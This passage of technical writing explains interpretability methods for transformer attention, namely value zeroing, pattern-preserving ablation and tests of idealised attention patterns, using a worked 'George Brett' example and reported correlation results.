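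Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, went further with a method called value zeroing. To measure how much position $t$ takes from position $s$ in one layer, they replace the value vectors at $s$ with zeros in every head and recompute the layer's output at $t$. If $z_t$ is the original output and $z_t^{\neg s}$ the new one, the score is the cosine distance between them:

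$$C_{t,s} = 1 - \cos\big(z_t^{\neg s},\, z_t\big)$$

Value zeroing keeps the keys and queries the same, so the attention weights do not change, whereas attention masking increases the weights on the remaining positions. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change the keys and queries, and so the whole attention pattern. Value zeroing also includes the effect of the layer's MLP and normalisation, which the length of an attention-weighted vector leaves out.

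In the earlier example, suppose the vector at "Brett" is $(1, 0)$ before the head writes to it. The start marker adds $(0.09, 0)$ and "George" adds $(0, 0.5)$, giving $(1.09, 0.5)$. Ignoring the MLP and normalisation, removing the marker's contribution leaves $(1, 0.5)$, which points in almost the same direction (cosine distance about 0.0006). Removing the contribution from "George" leaves $(1.09, 0)$, which is further away (cosine distance about 0.09). Value zeroing therefore gives "George" a score more than 100 times as high as the marker's, even though its attention weight is only one ninth as large.

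Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on grammatical agreement, using sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" with the verb hidden. Only "pictures" determines that the verb is "do" rather than "does", so a good measure should show that the hidden position draws on that word. BERT chose the right verb 96% of the time, so it presumably used the noun. But raw attention weights highlighted such words less than random scores did.

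Two further tests compared the measures with other evidence. The first checked whether a probe could tell singular from plural more easily at the hidden position in layers where that position seemed to draw more on the key word. The second checked whether a word's score, combined across layers, matched the drop in the correct answer's probability when the experimenters blanked out that word. The table gives rank correlations for the original BERT, with the values after further training on the task in brackets.

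| Measure | Correlation with probe results | Correlation with effect of blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weight | 0.10 (0.08) | −0.10 (−0.07) |
| Weight times vector length | 0.52 (0.56) | 0.19 (0.14) |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 (0.64) | 0.26 (0.31) |

Value zeroing did best on both tests, but its correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 are still weak. The probe comparison covers only a dozen or so layers. Mohebbi and colleagues tested only models that read text in both directions, unlike Pythia. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the true amount of mixing, so such a score can't be checked against it.

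A high value-zeroing score also doesn't show that the transfer matters to the task. The score measures how much one layer's output changes, and that change may have no effect on later layers. Replacing a value vector with zero removes any constant it supplies, so a position can get a high score without sending information specific to the prompt. For "George Brett", replacing the value at "George" with its average over many first names would avoid this problem. The experimenter could then calculate the score for every layer and look for late layers where it remains high.

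### Separating what a head writes from where later heads look

Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation to separate the information a head supplies to later heads' outputs from its influence on where those heads attend. They first ran the intact model and recorded every attention pattern. They then ran the model again, replacing the chosen head's output with zeros and forcing all heads to use the recorded patterns.

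In the text that repeats "George", ordinary ablation of the early head removes the information that "Brett" followed "George". The induction head's weight on "Brett" falls from 0.69 back to 0.1, and the model loses most of its ability to continue the name. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the weight stays at 0.69 and the induction head can still copy "Brett", so the prediction barely changes. The difference shows that the early head matters mainly because it guides later attention.

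The difference is not always large. Aoyama and Wilcox tried both methods in their reading-time experiments and found similar results. The calculation is simplest in models without MLP layers. With frozen attention patterns, such a model's output is a sum of separate terms (apart from normalisation), and the ablation removes exactly the terms that pass through the chosen head. MLP layers are nonlinear, so in models that have them, the effects of several heads don't simply add up.

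One version of the cut-off test replaces attention outputs only at "Brett" and uses the model's prediction at "of". If that prediction is wrong, the ablation might have removed information about the sport, or it might have changed the vector at "Brett" so that later heads no longer attend to it. Pattern-preserving ablation could help distinguish these explanations by forcing the heads at "of" to use their original patterns. If this restores the correct answer, the second explanation becomes more likely.

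Success with frozen attention patterns would not count as a pass, because the patterns come from the intact run and can contain the answer. Suppose head L19H24 attends to the name when the athlete plays baseball and to the start marker otherwise. Its recorded pattern would then show whether George Brett plays baseball, even if the experimenter replaced the vector at "Brett" with the same constant for every athlete. The sufficiency argument requires that no prompt-specific information enter after the cut-off, and a frozen pattern violates this condition.

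### What patterns are good for

Patterns are still useful for forming hypotheses that an intervention can test. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described such a test on two-layer models without MLPs. Redwood replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version of its apparent pattern, then compared the resulting change in loss with the change from ablating the head.

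For the head that seemed to read from the previous token, attending only to that token recovered 99% of the loss difference, so this rule almost completely described where the head needed to attend. For the induction head, a rule that attended to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and including matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. About a quarter of the effect therefore depended on details that someone describing the pattern by eye would have missed.

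The self-peeking control tests the claim that later heads at "Brett" read only from their own position and the start marker. If accuracy stays high, the small weights those heads gave to other tokens were not necessary for the answer.

Attention patterns can also help the experimenter decide what to ablate and which prompts to examine. If late heads attend to earlier name tokens mainly for athletes with long names, those athletes should form a separate group in the cut-off sweep. The experimenter can calculate value-weighted contributions for the heads that stand out in the plots, then ablate those with the largest contributions. Ablating some heads with unremarkable patterns is also worthwhile, because a search guided only by attention weights would miss a head that gives "George" a weight of 0.1 but gets most of its output from that token.
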